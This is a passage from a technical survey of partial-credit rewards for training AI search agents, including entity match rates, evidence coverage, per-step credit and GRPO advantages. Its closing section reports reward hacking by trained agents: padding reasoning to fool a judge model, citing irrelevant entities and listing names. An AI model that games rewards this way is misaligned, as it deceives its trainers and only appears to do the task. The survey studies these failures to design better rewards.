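An evaluator who controls what the agent can read doesn't need a judge to check the evidence. Huang and colleagues use a fixed copy of Wikipedia, cut into about 29 million passages of 100 words, and record which paragraphs contain the facts behind each question. A sub-question counts as covered once the agent's searches return every passage needed to answer it. For example, to cover the question of which university two people both attended, the searches must return a passage about each person.

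If $V$ is the set of sub-questions, and $c_v$ is 1 when the agent has covered sub-question $v$ and 0 otherwise, evidence coverage is

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} c_v.$$

A stricter version also takes prerequisites into account. It starts with an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds every covered sub-question whose prerequisites are already in $S$, until none are left to add. The score is $|S|/|V|$.

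Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belong to?" The agent's first search returned a passage about Naratheinkha, who reigned in those years, and another about Narathu, a king of the Pagan dynasty. Neither passage was the one recorded as evidence that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

| Sub-question | Required passage found? | Credit without prerequisites | Credit with prerequisites |
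|---|---|---|---|
| Who reigned from 1171 to 1174? | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Who was his father? | No | 0 | 0 |
| Which dynasty did the father belong to? | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The entity match rate would not reflect the missing link. With the two kings as the reference entities, it reaches 1 once the agent's thoughts name both, whether or not the agent knows that they were father and son.

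The agent can still find facts in any order under the stricter score. If a later search returns the passage about the father, the score rises from 0.33 to 1, because the dynasty now counts too. But that search then gets credit for both facts, even though an earlier one found the dynasty.

It isn't obvious which of the two scores is fairer. One argument for the stricter score is that an agent that doesn't know who the father was has no good reason to pick out Narathu's dynasty. But the agent might remember the family relation, or guess it from seeing the two kings side by side, and then it already has what it needs. The choice seldom matters. In 7,680 training rollouts, the two scores differed at some point in 310, or 4%, and the agent received credit for earlier evidence after a later search in 21.

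A more common weakness is that both versions accept only the recorded passages. One question asks where an American historian of visual media had been a professor since 1966. One agent found an introductory passage that identified him as Robert A. Rosenstone of the California Institute of Technology. The agent answered correctly, but its coverage was only 0.5 because it had not retrieved a separate passage about his career. A second agent gave the same answer but retrieved both passages, so its coverage was 1.

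Scoring by passage takes little work and is repeatable, because a program only has to compare passage locations. But someone has to build the questions and the collection together, and the method doesn't work on the open web.

### A reference answer for every hop

Links matter most when each answer becomes part of the next search. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions of this kind about stocks, funds and the economy, with one to six hops each. In one hop, the agent might have to find the liquor company with the highest revenue in the third quarter of 2024. If it picks a famous brand instead of checking the figures, every later search will be about the wrong company, although each step may look sensible.

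The benchmark stores a reference answer for each hop, 572 in total. These include dates, events and financial figures as well as names, so they capture details that an entity list would leave out. A rollout with a correct final answer scores 1. Otherwise its score is

$$0.5 \times \frac{k}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of intermediate answers and $k$ is the number that the agent's response contains. On a four-hop question, an agent that gives all three intermediate answers correctly and then fails scores 0.5, and one that gives two of them scores 0.33. No wrong answer can score more than half as much as a right one.

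Memory probably contributes little to these scores, since no model scored above 8.1% without search tools. As with the match rate, though, an early mistake usually lowers the score far more than a late one.

Averages of this score are also hard to interpret. An average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the answers were right and the rest earned no credit, or that every answer was wrong but the agents had found 60% of the intermediate answers. The best model in the published comparison, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, scored 31.1% on six-hop questions, compared with 64.4% for financial experts. Both figures include partial credit, so the shares of correct answers may be lower. Reporting accuracy separately from the intermediate score would avoid this problem.

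Preparing the reference answers takes the most work. Sixteen financial experts used public search engines to check every answer. That effort makes sense for a benchmark of 200 questions, but it would be hard to repeat for a training set of many thousands.

### Credit for the search that found a fact

A score for the whole rollout doesn't show which searches were useful. *EG-GRPO*, by Luo and colleagues, divides evidence coverage among the steps by crediting each fact to the step that first found it.

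One of their questions asks which academic journal published a writer's article on African literature with "polyphony" in the title. It also gives clues about a tour that ended in the year a film about a US president came out. Of the seven facts recorded as evidence, four concern the Carpe Diem Tour and the film *Lincoln*, and three concern the writer, Ken Walibora, and his article, which appeared in *Research in African Literatures*.

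After the rollout, a program condenses the tools' output into numbered blocks. For each fact, a judge model finds the earliest block that explicitly states it, ignoring anything the agent only inferred. The step that produced that block gets 1/7 for the fact. Suppose the first search returns a page with three of the facts about the tour, the second returns the same page, and the third finds the article and the three facts about it. The steps receive 3/7, 0 and 3/7, and the rollout's evidence coverage is their sum, 6/7.

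An agent could also search for the article directly, ignore the tour and the film, and still answer correctly with coverage of only 3/7.

An early search has more facts left to find than a late one, so Luo and colleagues compare the credit for a step only with that for other steps taken when the agent had found the same facts. If there are too few of these, they use steps at which it had found the same number of facts, and if there are still too few, all the steps on the question. They add a discounted share of the credit from later steps, so that a search also gets credit for discoveries it made possible. They don't use the links between facts, so the dynasty in the Burmese example would count immediately.

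The earlier method by Xu and colleagues uses the same principle but credits the step at which a page's address first appeared, even if the agent opened the page later. If a search at step 3 lists a page and the agent reads the relevant fact there at step 7, Xu's method credits step 3, while Luo's credits step 7 unless the search snippet already contained the fact. Xu and colleagues chose to credit the earlier step because they consider finding a useful query the hardest part of the search.

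The other difference is that Xu's method counts only pages that the agent cites in its final response. This excludes evidence that the agent retrieved and ignored, which Luo's method would credit, but it also excludes useful finds that the agent later abandoned. An agent that identifies the right candidate, drops it and then defends a wrong one will probably cite pages about the wrong one, so it gets no credit for the search that found the right one.

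Xu's judge confirms a relation only if the cited pages support both the relation and any hidden entity at either end. Each confirmed entity or relation is worth 0.03, divided equally among the pages that support it, and no step can receive more than 0.10. A search that lists the only supporting pages for four entities therefore gets 0.10 instead of 0.12.

Both methods depend on a model to interpret the evidence. Xu and colleagues checked 200 rollouts by hand and found that their judge was right about entities 96.0% of the time. Luo and colleagues' judge picked the correct first source for 94.0% of the facts, but their check covered only ten rollouts.

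Methods like these give most steps no credit. In Xu's rollouts, 16.5% of the steps in correct attempts turned up new evidence, compared with 7.0% in failed attempts. A search that scores zero may still have been useful, since an agent may have to look up several wrong candidates before it reaches the right one.

### Distance from the answer

First-exposure credit gives every fact the same weight, whether it leads straight to the answer or merely adds detail. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, instead weight each entity by its distance from the answer in a graph of related entities. If $d$ is the smallest number of links between an entity and the answer, the entity is worth

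$$c = 2^{-d}.$$

Their example asks which city the director of *Inception* was born in. The values below assume that the graph connects science fiction to the answer only through the film.

| Entity | Links from the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| London (the answer) | 0 | 1 |
| Christopher Nolan | 1 | 1/2 |
| *Inception* | 2 | 1/4 |
| Science fiction | 3 | 1/8 |

The score can add an entity's value twice, once when a search first returns the entity and again when the agent first names it in a later thought. A name the agent writes before any tool has returned it adds nothing at that point. This fixes two weaknesses of the match rate, because a guess or a memory doesn't count by itself, and the score distinguishes receiving a name from using it.

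However, the answer has the highest value, so a search can earn a lot by chance. "London" occurs on many web pages, and a search that happens to return one of them earns twice as much as the search that identifies Nolan, even if the agent doesn't yet know why London matters. This is less likely to happen when the answer is obscure.

Liu, Feng and colleagues tested whether distance reflects progress. After each step, they recorded the closest each rollout had come to the answer. The table gives the average number of links remaining.

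| After step | Correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 4.19 |

The difference at the first step is the most informative, since few agents will have reached the answer by then. At later steps, an agent that answers correctly has usually retrieved the answer already, which puts it at a distance of 0 by definition. The averages also cover different rollouts at different steps. A single rollout's smallest distance so far can never increase, so the rise from 2.56 to 4.19 must come from changes in which rollouts the average includes. Over all steps, a step's score had a moderate correlation of 0.33 with a correct final answer.

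Weighting entities by their distance from the answer suits questions whose entities form a chain. But in the question about Karl Weyprecht, the ship, the medal and the International Polar Year would probably each be one link from the answer, so each would be worth 1/2. The score would still not reflect that only the Polar Year distinguishes Weyprecht from Payer.

The method also depends on a good graph. For their Chinese questions, the researchers take graphs from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike and test them for shortcuts. They reject a graph if a search from a distant entity returns the answer directly, or if an agent could skip an entity on the path. These tests should leave fewer optional entities than an untested list would contain. For their English questions, a model extracts the graph from the facts that ASearcher recorded. Scoring needs no judge once the graph exists, but it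 measures distance from a definite answer, so it doesn't apply to open-ended questions.

### Scores for individual decisions

All the measures so far credit an agent for what it finds, and none lowers a step's score when the agent discards a good finding. Lu and colleagues' objection that entity signals cannot show whether a decision was valid therefore applies to graph distance too. Their own scorer checks each step against the clues recovered from the answer.

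Each step starts with a score of 1.0. The model then applies the following adjustments, and limits the result to between 0 and 2.

| What the agent does in the step | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

In the rollout about the skincare brand CeraVe, the agent scored 1.8 for connecting ceramides with the brand. It later confirmed two clues about L'Oréal in a single step, which would have scored 2.6 but was limited to 2.0. It then scored 0.2 for dropping CeraVe. Graph distance, like the match rate, would miss this mistake, because an agent keeps the credit for finding a candidate even after abandoning it.

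These scores capture differences between steps that a single verdict on the whole rollout can miss. Nearly 10% of the steps in failed rollouts scored above 1.0, and about 4% of the steps in successful rollouts scored below 1.0.

Lu and colleagues' objection is sound, but their scorer only partly addresses it, because the scorer is given the correct answer and the agent was not. Suppose an agent drops CeraVe because an outdated page lists another company as the brand's owner. That decision is sensible given what the agent has read, but it contradicts a correct clue, so the scorer may deduct 0.8. An agent that investigates the right clue on a hunch gets the full 0.8. The score therefore measures whether a step moved towards the known answer, which is not quite the same as whether the agent had good reasons for taking it.

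The rules also contain no deduction for repeating a search, so each step in a long unproductive run can score 1.0. The same clue could earn 0.8 several times if the agent keeps verifying it. Lu and colleagues report no comparison between the scorer's verdicts and human ones, so its error rate is unknown.

It also takes the most compute of these methods, because it needs one model call per step. Scoring 1,000 questions with eight rollouts of 100 steps each would take 800,000 calls. The citation-aware score would take 16,000 judge calls for the same rollouts, though each would involve more text.

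### What each measure needs and detects

The table compares these measures with the entity match rate.

| Measure | What it needs | What it detects beyond names | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity match rate | A list of names | Nothing | Support, links and wrong decisions |
| Citation-aware statements (Zhang and colleagues) | Cited responses and two judge calls per rollout | Unsupported facts, and facts unconnected to the answer | Near-misses at the last link, and copied sources |
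| Evidence coverage (Huang and colleagues) | A fixed collection with marked passages | Which required evidence the agent retrieved | Whether the agent used it, and other valid sources |
| Coverage with prerequisites (Huang and colleagues) | The same, plus the order of dependence | Missing links in a chain | Links the agent remembers or works out |
| Answers for every hop (*FinHopper*) | A checked answer for each hop | Wrong dates and figures as well as wrong names | How the agent reached each answer |
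| First-exposure credit (Luo and colleagues) | A list of facts and a judge | Which step found each fact | Overlooked evidence, and useful dead ends |
| Graph distance (Liu, Feng and colleagues) | A graph that includes the answer | Closeness to the answer, and use of retrieved names | Chance appearances of the answer, and wrong decisions |
| Clue-based step scores (Lu and colleagues) | Recovered clues and a model call per step | Dismissed clues and correctly rejected candidates | Whether a decision was reasonable at the time |

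## Using the rate as a training reward

When the entity match rate is part of the reward, its effect on the agent depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates.

### From rewards to updates

Zhao and colleagues, like most researchers who train search agents, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that dates from 2024 and first served to train models in mathematics. For each question, the agent produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and each rollout $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. The trainer converts the reward into an advantage:

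$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

The advantage is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's reward lies above or below its group's average. The trainer makes the text that the agent wrote in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less computation.

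Every token that the agent wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, from the first thought to the final answer. If $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, the trainer maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big).$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits, so moving a token's probability beyond them in one update doesn't improve the objective. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, eight wrong answers in a group all score 0, so the group doesn't change the model.

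### The E-GRPO reward

Zhao and colleagues call their version entity-aware GRPO, or E-GRPO. It keeps the formulas above and replaces the reward:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ \alpha\,\hat{\gamma}_i & \text{if the answer is wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{if the rollout has a format error or is too long.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_i$ is the normalised match rate, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.3. A correct rollout gets a reward of 1 even if it names none of the entities, and a wrong one gets at most 0.3. The agent that answered "Julius von Payer" named two of the three listed entities. If another rollout in its group had named all three, the agent's reward would have been $0.3 \times 2/3 = 0.2$.

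A rollout is too long if it exceeds 32,000 tokens or 40 tool calls. In preliminary experiments, training directly on these rollouts could make the agent's behaviour collapse, so the researchers leave their text out of the update. Their rewards of zero still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation, which affects the other rollouts' advantages.

### Three groups of eight

The table works out the advantages for three invented groups, with $\alpha = 0.3$.

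| Group of eight rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One correct; seven wrong that name nothing | 1 and seven zeros | +2.65; −0.38 for each zero |
| All wrong; one names a single entity | 0.3 and seven zeros | +2.65; −0.38 for each zero |
| One correct; one wrong with the highest match rate; one wrong with half that rate; five wrong that name nothing | 1, 0.3, 0.15 and five zeros | +2.51; +0.36; −0.10; −0.56 for each zero |

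With one correct rollout and seven zeros, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the correct rollout's advantage is $0.875/0.331 = 2.65$. (Some trainers divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when they calculate the standard deviation, which makes all these advantages about 6% smaller.)

When all eight answers are wrong and one rollout names a single entity, that rollout's advantage is the same, because $\alpha$ cancels:

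$$\frac{\alpha - \alpha/8}{0.331\,\alpha} = 2.65.$$

The trainer therefore pushes the agent towards this wrong rollout as strongly as it would towards the only correct answer in a group. It does so whether the rollout named one entity out of one or one out of ten, and whether the agent found the name or guessed it. A smaller $\alpha$ would not help. Huang and colleagues derive the same result for a bonus based on evidence coverage. The size of the bonus matters only when it is so close to zero that the tiny constant that prevents division by zero is no longer negligible.

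Partial credit is attractive mainly because it lets a model learn from groups in which every answer scored zero, but this only works if the rollouts earn different amounts of credit. In a sample of saved groups, Huang and colleagues found 183 in which every answer scored zero. Their coverage signal (the version that requires prerequisites) gave the rollouts different scores in only 35 of them. In the rest, all five rollouts had made the same measured progress, perhaps usually none.

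When the group contains a correct answer, partial credit can reinforce a wrong rollout that an outcome reward would penalize. In the last row of the table, an outcome reward would have given all seven wrong rollouts an advantage of −0.38. With the entity bonus, the best of them gets +0.36, so the trainer makes all of that rollout's text more likely, including its wrong answer. A wrong rollout gets a positive advantage whenever its reward exceeds the group's mean. The mean is at least the share of correct answers, so with $\alpha = 0.3$ this can only happen if at most two of the eight answers are correct. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it can happen with three.

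Rollouts that run out of space score zero, which lowers the group's mean and makes wrong rollouts more likely to get a positive advantage. In a group with one correct rollout, two wrong ones that each earn 0.3, and five that ran out of space, the mean is 0.2. Each wrong rollout then gets an advantage of +0.30 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update ignores the text of the five long rollouts, so it reinforces all three of the others, including the two wrong ones.

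### Gains over outcome-only training

Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on about 11,000 SailorFog-QA examples to teach them the format, then trained each fine-tuned model with GRPO and, separately, with E-GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on an offline copy of Wikipedia, and agents with 7 and 30 billion parameters on the live web. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly in a single attempt.

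| Agent and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | E-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained offline: average of seven benchmarks, offline | 60.2 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| The same agent on the live web | 64.7 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| 7B, trained on the web: GAIA | 31.7 | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| 7B, trained on the web: BrowseComp | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 30B, trained on the web: GAIA | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 30B, trained on the web: BrowseComp | 10.8 | 12.3 | 12.9 |

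The gains are consistent but mostly small, especially for the larger agent. Its 0.9-point gain on GAIA amounts to about one question out of 103. In the offline test, the 7B agent improved by 4.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.9 on HotpotQA, but only 1.6 on the harder MuSiQue. It also gained 4.3 points on Natural Questions, whose single-hop questions have few intermediate entities to miss. Either the training improved searching in general, or some of these differences are due to chance.

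E-GRPO's advantage was larger when an agent had three attempts and needed only one correct answer. On GAIA, the 7B agent trained on the web solved 44.7% of the questions this way both before and after GRPO, and 51.5% after E-GRPO. The researchers' explanation is that outcome rewards refine the routes that already succeed, while partial credit also preserves promising routes the agent hasn't yet completed. This fits the figures, but the researchers didn't measure how varied the routes were.

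During training, the E-GRPO agent made fewer tool calls than the GRPO agent and named more of the listed entities. The pattern was the same when training ran for 120 steps instead of 80. Both agents' accuracy levelled off, with E-GRPO still ahead. Fewer calls make an agent cheaper to run, but they don't always mean it is searching better. Zhang and colleagues saw tool calls fall under ordinary GRPO because the agent had learned to answer from the last few clues in the question without checking the others.

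The match rate and accuracy rose together under both methods, even though GRPO gives no credit for naming entities. Zhao and colleagues conclude that naming more entities leads to better answers. But E-GRPO's bonus for naming entities raises the match rate directly, so the higher rate doesn't show that the extra names caused the extra correct answers.

### The size of the bonus

Accuracy rose on all four web benchmarks as Zhao and colleagues increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.3, but fell on most of them at 0.5. They suggest that too large a bonus distracts the agent from getting the answer right. In groups with only wrong answers, $\alpha$ values of 0.3 and 0.5 produce identical advantages for the same rollouts, so if the drop isn't chance, it must begin in groups that contain a correct answer. There, the larger bonus gives wrong rollouts a positive advantage more often and narrows the gap between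 right and wrong rollouts.

The researchers also tried lowering $\alpha$ steadily from 0.3 to 0 over the first 60 of 80 steps. With this schedule, the 30B agent scored 48.2% on GAIA (48.5% with a fixed $\alpha$), 12.8% on BrowseComp (12.9%) and 47.3% on xbench-DeepSearch (46.7%). All-wrong groups keep their full effect until $\alpha$ reaches zero and then lose it at once, so the schedule is less gradual than it looks. To fade out partial credit in those groups, a trainer would have to scale down their advantages after standardising the rewards.

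### A less favourable comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with GRPO, E-GRPO and their own method, C-GRPO. They had an interest in showing that C-GRPO was better. Unlike Zhao's team, they used 2,234 questions from DeepDive, a set of questions that a program generated from knowledge graphs. Their agents started from models that produce long reasoning before they act, and could use up to 64,000 tokens per rollout in training. The researchers tested the agents with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table shows the results for the 30B agent.

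| Benchmark | GRPO, 64,000 tokens | E-GRPO, 64,000 tokens | GRPO, 128,000 tokens | E-GRPO, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 16.0 | 13.1 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.1 | 17.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 51.3 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GAIA | 51.1 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 55.3 |

With a 64,000-token limit, E-GRPO did clearly worse than GRPO on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. It barely beat the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, which scored 12.2% and 15.8% on them. On xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, E-GRPO was slightly ahead of GRPO. With 128,000 tokens, most of the gap on the first two benchmarks disappeared and E-GRPO's lead on the other two grew. This may be because the E-GRPO agent searched for longer and reached the smaller limit more often, which would be the opposite of what Zhao's team observed.

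The results for the 4B agent were mixed. With 64,000 tokens, E-GRPO scored 11.5% on BrowseComp against GRPO's 12.9%, but led by 2.7 points on xbench-DeepSearch and 1.9 on GAIA. Averaged over the four benchmarks, E-GRPO beat GRPO at both limits for the 4B agent and at the larger limit for the 30B agent. So even a rival's comparison shows a large failure only for the 30B agent at the smaller limit, which isn't evidence that the entity bonus is generally harmful.

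Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on DeepResearch Bench, which uses a judge model to score the research reports they write. The 4B agent scored higher when trained with E-GRPO than with GRPO (36.6 against 34.8), but the 30B agent scored lower (36.1 against 39.3). The 30B agent's E-GRPO score was also below the 37.5 it had before reinforcement learning.

### Credit for correct rollouts only

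C-GRPO gives no reward for wrong answers and uses partial credit to rank correct ones. A correct rollout receives 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on the share of the question's statements that it supports with citations and connects to its answer. To test whether restricting partial credit to correct answers mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained another 4B agent that could receive the statement credit even when its answer was wrong. The table compares agents trained with the different rewards, all tested with 128,000 tokens.

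| Reward for the 4B agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Entity credit for wrong answers (E-GRPO) | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| Statement credit for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Statement credit for correct answers only (C-GRPO) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |

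Allowing credit for wrong answers lowered scores by 4.2 points on BrowseComp and by more than 9 on each of the other benchmarks, leaving the agent worse than before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to positive advantages for wrong rollouts, which they say often occur early in training, when groups contain few correct answers and many rollouts that are too long. The worked examples above show how a wrong rollout can receive a positive advantage.

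Zhang and colleagues treat this as a warning about giving credit for failures in general, including the credit E-GRPO gives. But the statement score and the match rate reward different failures. The "Steven Spielberg" near-miss gets no statement credit, while an agent that answers "Julius von Payer" and cites good sources for the ship and the medal can get a lot. Extending the statement credit to wrong answers therefore encourages well-documented arguments for the wrong candidate. The entity credit did better on all four benchmarks, so it seems to matter too what a failure gets credit for.

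A separate rerun also suggests caution about C-GRPO's lead. Luo and colleagues trained 4B and 30B agents with GRPO and C-GRPO on their own questions and tested them with a 128,000-token context. On BrowseComp, C-GRPO led by 0.3 and 0.1 points, compared with the originally reported leads of 2.8 and 5.9. It still led by 3.4 and 4.6 points on GAIA, but did worse than GRPO for both agents on the newer of two xbench-DeepSearch sets. The rerun did not include E-GRPO.

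### Credit for the search that earned it

All these rewards still give one score to the whole rollout, so the trainer treats a near-miss's good searches and its wrong conclusion the same way. It reinforces both if the rollout's advantage is positive and discourages both if it is negative.

Huang and colleagues compared two ways of using the same evidence coverage in training. One adds a quarter of the rollout's coverage to its reward, so the credit affects every token, as in E-GRPO. The other leaves the reward unchanged and credits individual searches. At each search step, it compares how much new evidence the different rollouts found, standardises the differences, and adds the result to the advantage of the tokens in the search query. This can reinforce a good query without reinforcing the wrong answer that followed it. The researchers trained a 4B agent with each method and with several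 variations, then measured the average word-overlap F1 of its answers on seven benchmarks.

| Credit for evidence coverage | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 51.25 |
| Added to the whole rollout's reward | 52.64 |
| Given to the search that found the evidence | 54.34 |
| The same credit, shuffled among searches | 52.22 |
| Given to searches, only in groups with tied answer scores | 52.07 |
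| Given to searches, only in groups with differing answer scores | 54.02 |

Crediting the search more than doubled the gain. In the shuffled version, the researchers swapped credits between rollouts of the same question at the same step, so most credits went to a different search from the one that had produced them. Nearly a third of the gain remained. Misplaced credit may still help a little, or the remaining gain may be ordinary variation between training runs.

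The last two rows bear on the main argument for E-GRPO, that it can learn from groups in which every answer is wrong. Giving credit only in these tied groups raised F1 by 0.82 points, while giving it only in the other groups raised F1 by 2.77. Tied groups may have contributed little because few of them had any difference in coverage to learn from. The restrictions also reduced the total amount of credit, so the two figures don't measure exactly how much of the benefit came from each kind of group.

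Luo and colleagues also add credit for individual steps to the outcome advantage, and they also found that the weight on this credit matters. Their 4B agent's GAIA score rose from 34.7% to 45.9% as they raised the weight from 0 to 0.5, but at a weight of 1.0 the score was 37.2%.

It is also possible to protect good searches without giving a failed rollout any positive credit. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, only soften the penalty. If some rollouts in a group answered correctly, their method notes which documents those rollouts retrieved. It then looks at each search step in the failed rollouts and calculates $c$, the share of its documents that are among them. The step's negative advantage becomes

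$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1 - c).$$

A step that retrieved only such documents gets no penalty, but the wrong final answer still does. By this test, 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised in a 7B agent were probably correct. The test is crude but reasonable, since human reviewers judged 89 of 100 steps with $c = 1$ to be helpful.

Softening the penalties raised the agent's average F1 from 52.63 to 56.25. Part of this gain may come from milder penalties in general, because a version that halved the penalty on every intermediate step, good or bad, scored 55.1, compared with 56.7 for the full method. The researchers link heavy penalties to a common breakdown in which the agent starts producing gibberish. E-GRPO also reduces some penalties, by giving near-misses a higher reward, so part of its benefit may also come from milder penalties. The softened penalty has no effect in a group without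 a correct rollout, but the entity list can still help there.

### Variation between training runs

To judge a gain of one or two points, we need to know how much runs with the same reward differ. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 0.8 billion parameters nine times, using three seeds for each of three rewards, all based only on the final answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven benchmarks, for the best version of each agent from the first 180 training steps.

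| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1, with at least 0.1 for correct formatting | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Exact match only | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 |

With the same reward, the best and worst seeds differ by 3.0 to 5.2 points, and two seeds differ by 2.6 points on average. The test has 51,713 questions, so chance in the selection of questions can account for very little of these differences.

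By that standard, many of the published differences are unremarkable. E-GRPO's average gain in the offline test was 2.8 points, and whole-rollout coverage credit gained 1.39. In Zhang's comparison, the 30B agent lost 2.9 points on BrowseComp. Its 7.0-point loss on BrowseComp-ZH is harder to dismiss, although a score on one benchmark can vary more than an average over seven. For all these comparisons, the researchers report one trained agent per reward and setting. Zhang and colleagues ran three of their four tests three times, which reduces the effect of chance on an agent's answers but not on its training.

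The spread may be smaller for larger agents, especially if they start from a model that has already learned to search. As a rough check, we can compare three 30B agents that Zhao and colleagues trained with similar partial credit: one with a fixed $\alpha$, one with a decaying $\alpha$, and one that also counted variants of names. On each of the four web benchmarks, the three score within one point of each other, and all beat the GRPO agent. That makes it less likely that the fixed-$\alpha$ agent scored well just by chance. But only one GRPO agent was trained, so it may have scored poorly by chance, and the other three may have shared a seed.

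The small-agent study also gives some support to partial credit itself. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test counted exact matches. If the rewards made no difference, the chance that a reward picked in advance would always come last is 1 in 27, and the chance that any one of the three would is 1 in 9. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact matches were so rare that most groups of five received only zero rewards, but they did not record how often this happened. They also used the test questions to choose each agent's best version, and with longer training the exact-match reward overtook one of the others on one seed. Their partial credit is for words in the answer rather than entities found on the way.

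### Why the results disagree

Chance could explain most of the difference between Zhao's results and Zhang's, but it is less likely to explain all of it. The best candidate explanation for the rest is how often wrong rollouts received positive advantages, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. In saved rollouts from Huang and colleagues, adding a quarter of a similar coverage score to the reward changed the sign of only about 1% of the advantages in groups whose answer scores differed. E-GRPO probably changes the sign of more, because its normalisation can give a wrong rollout the full bonus for naming a single entity.

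The starting models may also help explain why the two teams' results differ. Zhang's agents began as reasoning models, which tend to write long thoughts and consider many candidates, so they have more chances to name a listed entity without making progress. Zhao's agents began as models without extended reasoning. If this explains the difference, the match rate would be a noisier reward for reasoning models, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The two teams' entity lists may also have differed in quality.

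How often the agent already succeeds should matter too. In *Can David Beat Goliath?*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained agents of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 7 billion, using only 144 rollouts per update. With so few rollouts, most of the small agents' attempts retrieved none of the required evidence, and agents trained with earlier methods soon stopped searching or made about one search per question. The researchers' reward gave equal weight to the answer and to evidence coverage. A 1.5B agent trained with it averaged 3.1 searches per question and answered 22.6% of questions exactly right, compared with 11.9% for the best of the earlier methods.

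Partial credit alone was not enough, because one of the failed methods also rewarded retrieval. Han and colleagues added four example rollouts from a stronger system to the first training groups, so that each group contained at least one successful search. If no rollout in a group earned full marks, the program cut off the best one after the last search that found new evidence and let the agent continue from there. If the new ending scored better, the new rollout replaced the worst one in the group. A program could use an entity list in the same way to choose where to restart, so that the agent learns from a better ending instead of the wrong answer.

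Trainers could test Zhang's explanation directly by recording how often E-GRPO gives wrong rollouts positive advantages in groups that contain a correct answer, then retraining with those advantages set to zero. If this removed the losses on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH over several seeds, the explanation would be right, and trainers could keep the entity bonus for groups where every answer is wrong.

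## How agents can raise the rate without reasoning better

Training on the entity match rate rewards an agent for writing certain names, which it can do without finding anything out. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. They have observed it with several scores that resemble the match rate, though apparently not yet with exact matching of names.

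### Padding and listing in trained models

The closest case comes from preliminary experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the rate. They had a judge model read the agent's thoughts and decide which listed entities it had found. The agent learned to lengthen its thoughts with phrases that sounded relevant but didn't contain the entities, and the judge gave it partial credit anyway. On the question about the explorer Karl Weyprecht, an agent might write at length about honours from learned societies without naming a medal. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

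Zhang and colleagues saw another kind of hacking when they removed one stage of their citation-aware score, the check that supported statements connect to the answer. Their agents learned to find entities that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. If a question mentions a village with a medieval church, thousands of villages fit, and an agent can cite a page about any of them. Without the check, the 4B agent's score fell from 17.5% to 15.1% on BrowseComp, from 24.7% to 20.8% on BrowseComp-ZH, from 54.0% to 47.7% on xbench-DeepSearch and from 50.2% to 44.0% on GAIA. It still beat the agent trained only on outcomes in all four benchmarks, so the hacking seems to have removed only part of the gain. These agents earned credit for statements only when their answers were correct, but that evidently didn't stop them from adding irrelevant entities.

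Using a fixed list of names prevents that trick, because only the recorded village counts. But an agent can still name many villages, and models trained on other tasks have learned to list names in this way.

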